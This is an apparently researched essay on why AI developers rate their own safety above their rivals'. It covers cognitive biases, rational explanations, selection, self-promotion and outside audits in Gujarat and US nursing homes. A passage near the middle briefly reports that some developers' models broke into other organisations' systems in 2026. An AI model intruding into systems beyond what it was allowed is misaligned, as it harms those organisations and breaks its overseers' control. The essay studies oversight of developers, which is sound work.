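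Other researchers have found the same pattern. People think they are better than others at driving in general but not at parallel parking, and athletes exaggerate their mental toughness more than their running speed. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) cite a survey in which 94% of college professors said their work was above average, and argue that people's tendency to define success in ways that favour themselves is crucial to such results.

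People can rate themselves highly even when they know others would disagree. In four experiments in Roy and Liersch's *I am a better driver than you think*, participants expected others to rate their driving lower than they rated it themselves, apparently because they were using their own idea of good driving. For less ambiguous skills, they expected others to agree with them.

People can also have a sensible reason for defining ability differently. In a mathematical model by Santos-Pinto and Sobel, people build up the skills they believe matter most, then judge themselves and others by those skills. As a result, nearly everyone can rate themselves above their peers, and the effect grows with the number of skills a task requires.

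AI safety requires many skills, and companies have invested in different ones. Anthropic emphasises how its models behave in simulated conversations. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI tests for a broader set of dangers. Mistral argues that openness lets independent people scrutinise a model. Each company could sincerely rate itself highly by the standard it has worked hardest to meet.

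Researchers could test whether vagueness is the cause by asking employees of five developers to rank all five on "safety", and then on how many days outside testers had with each company's latest model before its release. If vagueness is the cause, employees should favour their own company less in the second ranking, because the question is more precise. If they favour it just as much, vagueness isn't the main cause. The evidence for this explanation so far comes from students, drivers and athletes, so applying it to developers is an inference.

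Behavioral Scientist's *How to Remedy "Better-than-Average" Effects* recommends clear definitions, because people overrate themselves relative to others much less once they know what counts as good performance. Describing the comparison group more precisely seems to help less. Zell and colleagues found a better-than-average effect of similar size whether people compared themselves with "the average person" or with someone of the same age, sex and school. A survey of developers should therefore define the safety practice at least as carefully as it specifies which companies to compare.

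A company that writes its own definition of good safety practice may choose one that favours it. Clear criteria are more useful if an outsider sets them, or if several developers agree on them before any of them knows the results.

### Seeing bias in other people

People accept that bias is common but see less of it in themselves than in others. In *The Bias Blind Spot*, Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002) had 24 Stanford students read descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. The students rated the average American's susceptibility at 6.75 on a nine-point scale and their own at 5.31. In a second survey, 30 students also rated themselves as less biased than their classmates, though the gap was smaller.

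The second survey also covered three weaknesses that people notice in themselves sooner or later: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and underestimating how long a task will take. The students did not claim to be better than their classmates at avoiding these. People therefore seem to admit a fault more readily when they can see it in themselves.

Another of the paper's experiments tested whether a warning helps. Of 91 students, 79 (87%) rated themselves better than the average Stanford student across six traits. They then read that 70 to 80% of people show this tendency, and said how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) said it would rate them lower than they had rated themselves. Another 63% said their ratings were accurate, and 13% said they had been too modest. Some of them were presumably right. But if the 91 were typical of Stanford students and "average"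 means the median, only about half of the 91 would be above average. At least about 34 of the 79 would then have been wrong to rate themselves above average, which is more than the 19 who said they had overrated themselves.

The final experiment used pairs of students who took a fake test of social intelligence. One student in each pair, chosen at random, received a high score and the other a low one. In most pairs, the student with the high score considered the test more valid than their partner did. Pronin and colleagues then described this self-serving tendency to those pairs. The students thought the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test (4.30 on a seven-point scale) more than their own (3.57). On a second question, which used the word "self-protective" for the tendency, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

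*Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2007) gives two main reasons for the bias blind spot besides the wish to look good. People check themselves for bias by examining their own thoughts, but bias mostly works without their noticing. They also assume that they see things as they are, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees is biased. Expertise doesn't seem to remove the blind spot. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* cites research on forensic experts, who saw bias as a problem among their colleagues but found much less of it in their own judgements.

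A safety team might have to decide whether an unclear test result should delay a release. Its members ask themselves whether the release date has influenced them, remember reasoning only about the evidence, and conclude that it hasn't. When they read a rival's system card, they can't see the rival's reasoning, but they can see that the rival had a product to sell. Each team would then think the other more compromised, even if both were equally careful.

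One could test this by giving safety staff at several developers the same ambiguous result and telling a random half that it came from their own company and the rest that it came from a rival. If staff called the result reassuring more often when they thought it was their own company's, that would be direct evidence of bias. Asking them whether they were biased would reveal little. A training course on bias might not help much either, since the students who read about the effect stood by their ratings.

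### Forgetting that rivals are good too

Someone can judge their own ability correctly and still rank themselves too high against others because they give too little thought to the competition. Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo published an experiment on this in 1999, using a game about starting a business. Danková and Servátka (2019) describe the rules in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*. Each player has $10 and decides whether to enter a market with room for, say, four successful businesses. The four highest-ranked entrants win $20, $15, $10 and $5, and every other entrant loses the $10. If ten players enter, four win a total of $50 and six lose a total of $60, so the entrants lose $10 as a group.

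In half the rounds the ranking was random, and in the other half it depended on the players' scores in puzzles or a trivia quiz. Players also forecast how many people would enter, and earned $1 for each correct forecast. More players entered when the ranking depended on skill. Entry was highest in groups who had known when they signed up that skill would affect their earnings. The forecasts suggest that underestimating the number of competitors was not the main reason players entered.

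Camerer and Lovallo called the mistake "reference group neglect". Collins explains in *Overconfidence* that people had volunteered because they thought they were good at quizzes, and they seemed to forget that the other volunteers had done the same. Real entrepreneurs show a similar gap. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg found in 1988 that 81% of 2,994 entrepreneurs gave their own business at least a 70% chance of success, but only 39% gave a business like theirs that good a chance.

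An AI company could make the same mistake. People who worry about the dangers of AI may join a developer because they expect to make it more careful than its rivals. They see how able and worried their colleagues are, and may forget that rivals have hired people with the same worries. If so, we would expect staff to overrate their employer relative to its rivals most in areas where every developer has recruited heavily. We would also expect too many companies to start developing AI, each believing it will be more careful than the others.

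However, the experimental support for this is weaker than for vague standards or the blind spot. Six of Camerer and Lovallo's eight sessions included only men. Danková and Servátka repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence that betting on skill increased entry. People who had signed up knowing that skill would count entered less often, because the women among them tended to stay out. This was reasonable, since they scored lower than the men on a quiz about sports and current events. In a second experiment, which used an addition task, betting on skill made no difference to entry.

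Difficulty may also reverse the effect. Collins describes a 2007 experiment by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered markets that looked hard. Like Moore and Healy's findings on hard tasks, this suggests that developers would underrate themselves against their rivals on work as hard as safety. Developers also know more about their rivals than the players in these games, who knew almost nothing about each other, because they can read rivals' system cards and hire rivals' former employees. Neglect of rivals is therefore the least certain of these explanations for why developers rate themselves highly.

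### From individuals to organisations

A careful process for drafting, editing and approving a company's self-rating can average out many of the employees' mistakes if they make different ones. It can't remove a mistake they all share, and people at the same company read the same test results, hear the same arguments and may own stock in it.

People also extend this favouritism to others. Zell and colleagues cite studies in which participants rated their romantic partners, their children and even randomly chosen strangers as above average. The students in Pronin and colleagues' first survey thought one of their parents was less biased than the average American. One explanation is that people rate any specific individual more favourably than an abstract average. An employee who compares their own company with the typical AI company might favour their employer for the same reason.

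The World Management Survey, which the economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen began in the early 2000s, provides some of the best evidence on whole companies. Interviewers ask managers open questions about 18 practices, such as how the company tracks its performance and decides whom to promote, and score each answer from 1 to 5 without telling the managers about the scoring. At the end, they ask managers to rate how well the company is run from 1 to 10, leaving aside their own contribution. Most managers rated their company well above the middle of the scale, and their ratings were almost unrelated to the interview scores.

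The two scores were almost unrelated, which suggests that managers know even less about how their company compares than individuals know about their own ability. The scores use different scales, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't show how much the managers overestimated. A trained outsider scored the details here, whereas in BCG's survey executives supplied both the general rating and the detailed one.

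An interviewer could use the same approach at an AI developer by asking a manager to describe the last test for dangerous abilities, who could have stopped the release, and when someone last stopped one. If AI developers resemble the companies in the survey, a manager's overall opinion of their company's safety would add little to those answers. But most of the surveyed companies were ordinary manufacturers, and managers at AI developers may know more about their rivals because people often move between AI companies.

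Supervisors can also see their own conduct differently from the people who work for them. In *Supervisor-Subordinate (Dis)agreement on Ethical Leadership*, Kuenzi, Brown and colleagues (2018) compared supervisors' ratings of their own ethical leadership with their subordinates' ratings of it. Ethical leadership here means behaving well and getting others to do the same, for example by talking about standards and rewarding people who keep them. On average, supervisors rated themselves higher than their subordinates rated them. Misconduct was more common in work groups where the supervisor's self-rating was higher than the subordinates' rating.

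Kuenzi and colleagues don't assume that the subordinates were right, since honesty is hard to observe and a supervisor may do a lot that staff never see. The results also don't show that an inflated self-rating causes misconduct, because a group that breaks rules may resent its supervisor and give low ratings.

The gap still resembles what Mills's sources described at frontier developers, where employees complained that executives had lost touch with the risks. A survey could measure how common the gap is at AI companies by asking executives and staff the same questions, such as whether an engineer who wanted to delay a release would be listened to. Executives would probably give more favourable answers.

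Employees' attachment to their company might also raise their rating of it. Researchers use "identification" to mean how far people treat membership of an organisation as part of who they are. Someone who identifies strongly with a developer may take criticism of its safety personally. This suggests that staff who identify most with their company would rate its safety highest, whatever they know about its practices.

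A 2003 study of managers and employees at a hospital found that how strongly people identified with the hospital, and how close-knit they believed it to be, influenced how ethical they thought it was compared with other organisations. However, people who considered themselves more ethical than others tended to rate the hospital's ethics lower.

People who overrate themselves may still rate their organisation poorly, because an organisation consists largely of other people. A nurse who thinks she is more honest than most of her colleagues therefore has a fairly low opinion of the hospital's staff. Similarly, a safety researcher who believes that few colleagues take the risks seriously may overrate herself and judge her company harshly.

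The hospital result is a serious objection to the idea that companies overrate themselves because their employees do. It suggests that individual overrating doesn't simply add up to corporate overrating, and may partly cancel it. But the result concerns ethics at a single hospital, and a developer's public claims come from a few leaders rather than its whole staff. A chief executive who has shaped the company may find it harder than a nurse does to think well of herself and badly of the organisation. Researchers could test whether the hospital's pattern holds at AI developers by asking employees how careful they are compared with their colleagues, and how careful their company is compared with its rivals. If it does, the employees most confident about themselves would be the least confident about the company.

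### Incentives that change what people believe

Money can distort a judgement even when nobody intends to deceive. Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman made this argument about financial auditors in 2006, after a series of American accounting scandals. A company chooses and pays the auditor who checks its accounts, so an auditor who objects too often may lose a client. They used the term "moral seduction" for the way pressure from conflicts of interest builds up gradually, often without professionals realising how far it has compromised them. Experiments on auditors' pay have tested parts of this idea.

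Suppose an auditor accepts a generous but defensible estimate of what a client's stock is worth. The next year's estimate is slightly more generous, but looks reasonable beside the last one. After five years the figure may be far from anything the auditor would have accepted at the start, even though the auditor never decided to lie.

A developer's safety staff are in some ways in a harder position. They work for the company whose models they judge, they may own its shares, and they have few fixed scientific rules to follow. Moral seduction could occur in a case like Anthropic's poll of 18 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.5 could replace an entry-level researcher. There is no evidence that the 18 were wrong, but they all worked for the company that would have had to take extra precautions if the answer had been yes.

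Moral seduction predicts that developers will interpret unclear results in favour of release more often than against it, and that their standards will loosen in small steps, each with a plausible argument. Four developers have weakened their promises to pause, which fits the second prediction but also fits an honest change of mind, or a cynical one. A better test would be to collect a developer's unclear results over several years, remove the company's conclusions, and have people with no stake in the company judge the same evidence. If moral seduction is at work, they should recommend delay more often than the company did.

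Developers have recently made some decisions despite pressure to release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after disappointing alignment tests, and Anthropic delayed training its next model. But moral seduction is mainly a theory about ambiguous evidence, and the failure at OpenAI was reportedly clear.

The theory also implies that an evaluator can learn only so much by comparing a developer's internal documents with its public claims. When incentives have already changed what people believe, the documents and claims will agree, and both may be wrong. Penalties for false statements would do little to correct this, and rewarding accuracy may not be enough either. Zell and colleagues cite experiments in which people kept overrating their performance even when researchers paid them for unbiased answers.

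### The argument that AI developers share these biases

Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, apply research on biases to AI developers, safety researchers and policymakers. They reviewed existing work and selected the biases that seemed most relevant, leaving out those with weaker evidence or no clear connection to AI safety. They argue how these biases might affect these groups and suggest ways to test their arguments, but they did not measure bias in anyone at an AI company.

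One argument concerns the availability heuristic, the habit of relying on whatever comes easily to mind. A team preparing a product may set safety goals around its obvious harms and miss others. This could make a developer overestimate its own safety without any vanity or commercial pressure. If the team has thought of ten dangers and guarded against nine, it will feel 90% safe, even if there are actually 30.

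Repetition may be another cause, because it makes statements seem truer. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that the public could come to believe a company's products are safe because the company keeps saying so. The effect might be stronger among employees, who hear those statements most often, though Davies and Roy-Stang don't claim this.

Cognitive biases can explain almost any outcome, which is a weakness of using them to explain self-ratings. Davies and Roy-Stang note that researchers have identified more than 200 biases, with overlapping names and no agreed system for classifying them. The availability heuristic could make people underrate an unprecedented catastrophe, because nobody remembers one, or overrate the danger after a week of alarming headlines. A bias helps to explain a developer's self-rating only if we can use it to predict whether the rating will be too high or too low.

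The prediction about overlooked harms is specific enough to check. Davies and Roy-Stang propose that organisations could require teams to document many possible risks before choosing which to work on. An outside group could draw up its own list for the same model and compare it with the team's. SaferAI gave most companies' frameworks near-zero scores for seeking out unlisted dangers, which is already some reason for concern.

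## How most developers could rate themselves above average without bias

Most developers could rate themselves above average even if their staff had none of these biases. Most simply, a few very low scores could pull the mean below most developers' scores. That doesn't happen on the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, where only four of the nine companies exceed the mean score of about 1.27. Other explanations apply even if "average" means the median.

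### Clean records

Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that most people can rationally believe they are better than the median, because each has learned something about their own ability but can't be certain of it.

Suppose half of all AI firms are careful and have a 10% chance of a safety incident each year, while the other half are careless and have a 50% chance. Every firm knows these figures but not which kind it is. Out of 100 firms, 45 careful and 25 careless ones will get through the year without an incident. A firm with a clean record can therefore put its chance of being careful at 45 out of 70, or 64%. So 70% of firms conclude that they are probably in the better half, though only 50% are. The 25 careless firms among them are mistaken, but they reasoned correctly from what they knew.

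In an early draft, Benoît and Dubra made the same point with an example about drivers. In it, 60% of drivers avoid an accident, and each of them rightly concludes that they are probably among the most skilled third.

The result reverses if incidents are common. If careful firms had a 50% chance of an incident and careless ones 90%, 70% of firms would have one, and each of those would put its chance of being careful at 36%. Most firms would then reasonably rate themselves below the median.

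Real developers may learn less from a clean record, because a careless company may also be bad at noticing incidents. If the careless firms in the first example noticed only a fifth of their incidents, they would record them at the same 10% rate as careful firms that noticed all of theirs, and a clean record would be no evidence of care. Anthropic and OpenAI don't have clean records, since both reported in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

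### A test that does reveal bias

In the first example, the 30 firms that had an incident include only 5 careful ones, so each puts its chance of being careful at 17%. Across all 100 firms, the stated chances average 50% (70% of 64% plus 30% of 17%). The average will be 50% in any large group where everyone starts from the right figures, reasons correctly and answers honestly, because half the firms are in the better half. A clearly higher average therefore indicates bias, but the number of firms that call themselves better than the median doesn't.

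People rarely say how sure they are of a public claim, but there is still a limit on how many can rationally make it. In a large group of rational people, the share who make a claim, multiplied by the lowest chance any of them gives it, can't exceed the share for whom it is true. For example, at most 62.5% of people can rationally be 80% sure that they are in the better half. The limit is higher when people are less sure. In the American survey described earlier, more than 90% of drivers thought they were safer than the median, which could be rational if most of them were only slightly more than half sure.

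Benoît and Dubra used similar limits to re-examine Svenson's 1981 survey of student drivers. They assumed that students who placed themselves in a group thought they had at least an even chance of being that good or better. Under that assumption, up to 80% of students could put themselves in the safest 40% without bias, and about 66% of the Swedish students did. The limit for the most skilled 20% is 40%, and 46% of the American students put themselves there. That is 6 percentage points over the limit, whereas simply comparing 46% with 20% would give an excess of 26 points.

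Anthropic's phrase "likely the best-aligned" implies at least an even chance of being first. Across many groups of five developers, on average no more than two per group could rationally say the same. Of the public statements recorded earlier, only Anthropic's made a claim that strong, so the statements don't show bias across the industry.

The averaging test is less reliable with only a few companies. Suppose there are two firms, one careful and one careless, and each knows only its own record. In 45% of years neither has an incident, and both rightly put their chance of being the careful one at 64%, though only one is. Asking 100 employees at each firm wouldn't solve this, because everyone at a firm would be judging the same record. Asking about many separate practices, or over several years, would help more. The five-company survey proposed earlier could therefore show that employees ranked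 their own companies too high, but not that they were biased.

A mistake that every firm shares can also raise the average self-rating. Suppose attackers are inactive for a year, so even careless firms have only a 10% chance of an incident, but no firm knows this. Then 90% of firms have clean records and put their chance of being careful at 64%, which raises the average estimate across all firms to about 60%. An organiser can reduce this problem by telling people how the whole group has done in the past before asking them to judge themselves.

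### What happened when researchers ran such tests

*Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013) reports two experiments with easy quizzes. In the first, 129 people chose between bets before taking the quiz. They could win $10 either by scoring in the top half or through a random draw with a 50% chance, and 74% bet on their score. Despite this apparent overconfidence, many of them were evidently not very sure of themselves, since over a fifth switched to the draw when its odds rose to 60%.

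About 52% of participants preferred a bet on reaching the top 30% to a draw with a 50% chance. That share was within the rational limits, and the bias appeared only when the researchers checked the scores. Because these participants had turned down a 50% chance to bet on themselves, at least half of them should have reached the top 30%, but only a third did.

In the second experiment, 74 people estimated their chance of scoring in the top half, and the average estimate was 67%. Those who had answered all five practice questions correctly gave themselves a 71% chance on average, and 71% of them succeeded. Those who had got three or four right were almost as confident, but only about 40% of them succeeded.

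*Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2010) reports a similar result from a different test. Researchers gave 1,016 trainee truck drivers an IQ test and a number test, and paid them $2 for correctly guessing which fifth of their group they were in. If the trainees had reasoned correctly, the largest share of those who placed themselves in a given fifth would have belonged there, but their answers didn't fit this pattern.

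Not every test has found bias. In a 2009 version of their paper, Benoît and colleagues reported that their experiment could not rule out unbiased reasoning. In the 2013 version, they cite two earlier experiments, one of them Moore and Healy's, that found no systematic overplacement, and they consider the frequency and size of the bias an open question.

Even the studies that find overconfidence may exaggerate it, because people seem to like betting on themselves. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, tested this on students in Amsterdam and Munich. Under the usual method, where students chose between a bet on their quiz result and a bet on a random draw, their estimated chance of reaching the top half averaged 64.2%. Under a new method, where both bets depended on the student's own skill, it averaged 54.5%. Unbiased estimates would average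 50%, so at least two thirds of the apparent overconfidence came from something other than the students' beliefs about their skill.

The remaining 4.5 points were too many to be due to chance, so the students may have had a small bias. But these experiments used short tests with clear scores, and AI developers have no such scores for safety.

### Different priorities

Developers can agree on every fact and still disagree about who is safest. Suppose three developers are scored on testing, security and openness, and each gets 9 out of 10 on a different one and 5 on the other two. Each developer gives its own strength 60% of the weight and the other two parts 20% each.

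A developer then scores itself 7.4 (60% of 9, plus 20% of 5, plus 20% of 5). It scores each rival 5.8 (60% of 5, plus 20% of 9, plus 20% of 5). Each of the three puts itself first by 1.6 points, though they would tie at 6.3 with equal weights.

The developers already accept the same test results, so publishing more would not settle this disagreement. An evaluator could check whether priorities are the cause by asking each developer to score all three companies on each part separately. If the developers agree on those scores and disagree only about the total, their priorities are the cause.

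This explanation works only for a developer that is best at something. No set of domain weights would put Google DeepMind or Meta first on the Future of Life Institute's index, though either company could still be best at something the index leaves out.

A developer may also have chosen its priorities because they make it look good. One check is whether they change when a rival overtakes it in its best area. Even sincere priorities can hide danger, since a thief needs only one weakness in a company's security. All three developers would get 5 if they were scored by their weakest part.

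### Knowing more about yourself than about your rivals

A developer knows more about its own practices than about its rivals'. In Moore and Healy's theory, this kind of gap in knowledge is enough to explain why people rank themselves too high relative to others on easy tasks and too low on hard ones.

Suppose a student expects everyone to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, then finishes it feeling that she scored 9. She can't be sure, so she gives this feeling 80% of the weight and her earlier expectation 20%, and estimates her own score at 8.2. Her feeling is a poorer guide to other people's scores, so she gives it only 40% of the weight when estimating theirs, which gives 6.6. If everyone actually scored 9, she has underestimated her own score by 0.8 points but overplaced herself relative to the others by 1.6.

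On a hard quiz where everyone scores 1, the same weights give her estimates of 1.8 for herself and 3.4 for the others. She now overestimates her own score but thinks she did worse than everyone else.

Moore and Healy tested the theory on 82 students, who each took 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions. After each quiz, the students estimated their own score and that of another participant chosen at random. The table shows the average errors. A positive number in the last column means that students overestimated their score relative to the other participant's.

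| Quizzes | Average score | Error about own score | Error about own lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | -0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | +0.79 | -1.36 |

The students learned the true scores after every quiz, but their errors didn't steadily shrink over the 18 rounds.

In a 1999 study by Kruger, people on average placed themselves at the 65th percentile for driving and the 25th for programming. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated the study with 756 American online workers and confirmed the reversal. They also varied the difficulty of each activity, for example by asking about juggling two balls or four. People rated themselves above average on the easy versions and below average on the hard ones.

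But Kruger explained the pattern as a bias. He thought people focus on their own skill and forget that others find the task just as easy or hard. The pattern alone can't show that people are reasoning well. Seeing other people's results should correct those who only lack information, but it may not correct those who fail to consider others.

For AI developers, routine safety testing is like an easy quiz. Most leading companies can run standard safety tests before a release, so each is likely to slightly underestimate how well it does this and still think it does better than its rivals. Moore and Healy also cite evidence that people overrate themselves relative to others more on common virtues that others can't see, such as honesty, than on visible ones, such as friendliness. Developers are therefore likely to overrate themselves relative to their rivals more on internal practices, such as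 letting staff delay a release, than on tests that everyone publishes.

Controlling systems that far exceed human abilities is more like a hard quiz, and no company scored above a D+ on it. We would therefore expect developers to overestimate their own control but believe that their rivals have more.

Developers with no results yet should have no reason to rate themselves above their peers. Before each quiz, Moore and Healy's students expected an average score of 5.36 for themselves and the same for the other participant. Private information therefore can't easily explain why a developer would claim to be ahead in controlling superhuman systems, which none has yet done.

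The wording of the question could reverse these predictions. Avoiding a rare disaster is an easy task in Moore and Healy's sense, because most people succeed. Smokers, for example, overestimate their chance of getting lung cancer but think they are at less risk than other smokers. A developer could likewise warn sincerely that its models might cause a catastrophe and still believe that a rival's models are more likely to cause one. It might rate itself below its rivals at "controlling superhuman AI" but above them at "avoiding a disaster this year".

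### Choosing the company you trust

Employees may rate their company's safety highly because that opinion led them to join. Suppose five companies are equally safe, and 1,000 researchers each form an honest but imperfect opinion of all five. If each researcher joins the company they consider safest, every employee will rank their own employer first.

Many people choose a job for the pay or the location. If only 40% choose for safety and the rest ignore it, then 52% of employees will rank their own company first (all of the 40%, plus a fifth of the other 60%). Without any selection, the figure would be 20%. Employees who lose confidence in their company's safety are also more likely to leave, which adds to the effect.

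Employees can also overestimate their company's safety if they joined it because it looked safest. When several companies are equally safe, a researcher has usually judged the one that looks best too generously. If opinions are typically off by about one point on a ten-point scale, the top-rated of five equally safe companies will look about 1.2 points safer than it is. A careful researcher would lower the estimate to allow for this, but would still rank that company first.

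The experimental evidence for selection is indirect and mixed. Camerer and Lovallo's market game supports it, since people who had volunteered for a contest of skill entered the market most often. But Moore and Healy advertised their experiment as "Tons o' Trivia", and the people who signed up did not expect to beat one another.

Selection more obviously explains what staff believe than what companies claim, since a few leaders approve the claims. But it may affect leaders too. Someone who founds an AI company to make AI safer has probably already decided that existing companies aren't careful enough.

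An outside survey could ask new employees to rank the developers in their first week and again a year later. They should already rank their employer highly in the first week if selection is the cause, and rank it higher by the end of the year if working there is the cause. As with the five-company survey, the second round would have to include people who had left.

### Claims that nobody needs to believe

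The other explanations depend on developers believing what they say, but a marketing claim may not reflect anyone's belief. Suppose five developers each privately put their chance of being the safest at 20%, but all five advertise that they are the safest. Their beliefs are reasonable, but at least four of the advertisements are false. The averaging test is therefore useful only for private answers.

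People also promote themselves when they have nothing to sell. In *Image and Misreporting*, Ewers and Zimmermann (2015) had people take a quiz and then report how well they had done, either privately or to an audience. People could earn the most by telling the truth, but they reported significantly better results to an audience than in private.

Burks and colleagues found a similar influence among the truck drivers. Among trainees who scored above the median for social dominance on a personality test, 55% placed themselves in the top fifth on the IQ test, compared with 33% of the others. In both groups, 20% were actually in the top fifth. The more dominant trainees may have been trying to impress the researchers, or they may have convinced themselves first, so this experiment can't fully separate self-promotion from sincere bias.

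The experiments do suggest that people exaggerate when it costs them little. In the 2013 quiz experiment where people stated their chances, overstating them by 30 percentage points cost less than 54 cents on average. A vague claim such as "industry-leading" may cost a developer nothing and might win customers.

### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes can affect the same company. A developer might be best at testing, give testing the most weight, attract staff who share that priority and then advertise its lead. The table includes sincere bias for comparison.

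| Cause | Observation that would distinguish it | Whether it exists for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere bias | Over many questions, private estimates of the chance of being in the better half average well above 50%, even after people see their rivals' evidence | No; public claims don't state such chances |
| Clean records | Companies without incidents rate themselves highly, companies with incidents rate themselves low, and the stated chances average about 50% | No; some incidents are public, but there are no matching self-ratings |
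| Different priorities | Companies agree on the score for each practice, and their leads disappear when they use the same weights | Partly; scorecards grade separate practices, but developers haven't graded one another on them |
| Private information | Companies overplace themselves on easy tasks and underplace themselves on hard ones, and both errors shrink when they see their rivals' evidence | No; this would take an experiment with developers' staff |
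| Selection | New employees already rank their employer first when they arrive, mainly those who chose it for safety | No; the surveys described earlier didn't follow new employees |
| Promotion | A company's private ratings are lower than its public claims | Partly; Mills's sources described private doubts at Anthropic and OpenAI, but said almost nothing about rank |

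## Which outside checks corrected inflated self-reports in other industries

Hardly anyone has been able to compare an AI developer's reports about its own safety with the facts, but researchers have made such comparisons in other industries. The best evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

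### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Under the original rules, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required auditors to hold technical degrees and renew their certificates every two years, limited them to three consecutive years at the same plant, and let the regulator bar them for false reports.

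The prices suggest that many of these audits were not real. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), but a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 to carry out. An auditor who took every reading would have lost money, and a reputation for leniency would have attracted clients. The pressure resembles the moral seduction described earlier, though these auditors seem to have invented numbers.

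The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put a random half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. Each of these plants had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. The researchers paid the auditors from a central pool, so a plant could not reward a favourable report. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors earned a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, but in the second year their pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

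Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at plants still under the old rules. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 41% were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. This clustering was suspicious because readings in that range would make a plant appear compliant without drawing attention.

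Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported about 85% of readings as within the limits, while the colleges found 56%. The new rules cut the gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting continued at plants under the new rules, where 39% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

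About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than plants under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The 0.21 figure depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. It shrank to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

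The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where it found pollution at up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it found pollution above ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed plants' behavior mainly where an honest result was likely to bring a severe penalty.

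Duflo and colleagues tested all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but no randomised group went without them. The researchers argue that the changes reinforce each other. Without the repeated readings, an auditor could have taken both the higher fee and a bribe, and a reputation for leniency would still have won business if auditors had not been assigned at random.

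The new system still had gaps. Each year, 30% of the plants under the new rules submitted no audit. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters just for the visit. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from less pollution at $7,300.

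### Nursing homes that helped to grade themselves

In the US rating system for nursing homes, outsiders check only part of each rating. The federal agency that runs Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, gives each home one to five stars. Independent inspectors visit about once a year and give the home its initial star rating. The home then reports its own staffing levels and quality of care. Five stars on either measure can add a star to the overall rating, and one star on either can remove one, so a home that inspectors consider average can end up with five stars.

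Nursing homes have a financial incentive to get high ratings. *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) found that three-star homes made an average profit of about $10 per resident per day, and five-star homes about $17. Between 2009 and 2013, the share of homes with four or five stars rose from 35% to 55%. The homes might have improved, or learned to report better numbers.

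Han and colleagues studied 1,219 nursing homes in California. A home's self-reported stars had a correlation of only about 0.2 with its inspection stars from the same year, and of -0.09 with those from the next year. Patient complaints were also more closely related to inspection stars than to self-reported ones. Among homes with five stars overall, those with five inspection stars averaged 2.4 complaints, and those with only three averaged 4.1. Among homes with the same inspection stars, complaints mostly did not differ between those that had raised their overall rating through self-reports and those that had not.

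Neither result proves that homes cheated. Inspections and staffing reports measure different things, so they could correlate weakly even if homes reported honestly. The complaint records also included some that Medicare had already used in its ratings, which may have made the inspection stars look like better predictors than they were.

Han and colleagues then estimated how many homes had inflated their ratings. They used 1,345 yearly records that appeared uninflated, because self-reporting had not raised the rating and complaints were low, to predict the highest rating that each of the other 3,033 records should have had. The actual rating exceeded this maximum in 184 records, about 6%. A looser cut-off flagged 12.5%. The journal version, *Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018), gives a range of 6% to 8.5%.

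These are percentages of the suspect records, not of all homes, and no one confirmed that the flagged homes had inflated their self-reports. The method could miss a home that exaggerated only slightly. It could also flag an honest home that had improved, because its standard for honest reporting came only from records where self-reporting had never raised the rating.

The inspections limited how much self-reports could inflate a home's rating, because a home with one star from the inspectors could get at most two overall. Since late 2014, Medicare has also added payroll information to the staffing reports. A payroll would be harder to fake than a form, but Han and colleagues thought the system was still open to manipulation because it relied on self-reports.

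### A chemical industry code without penalties

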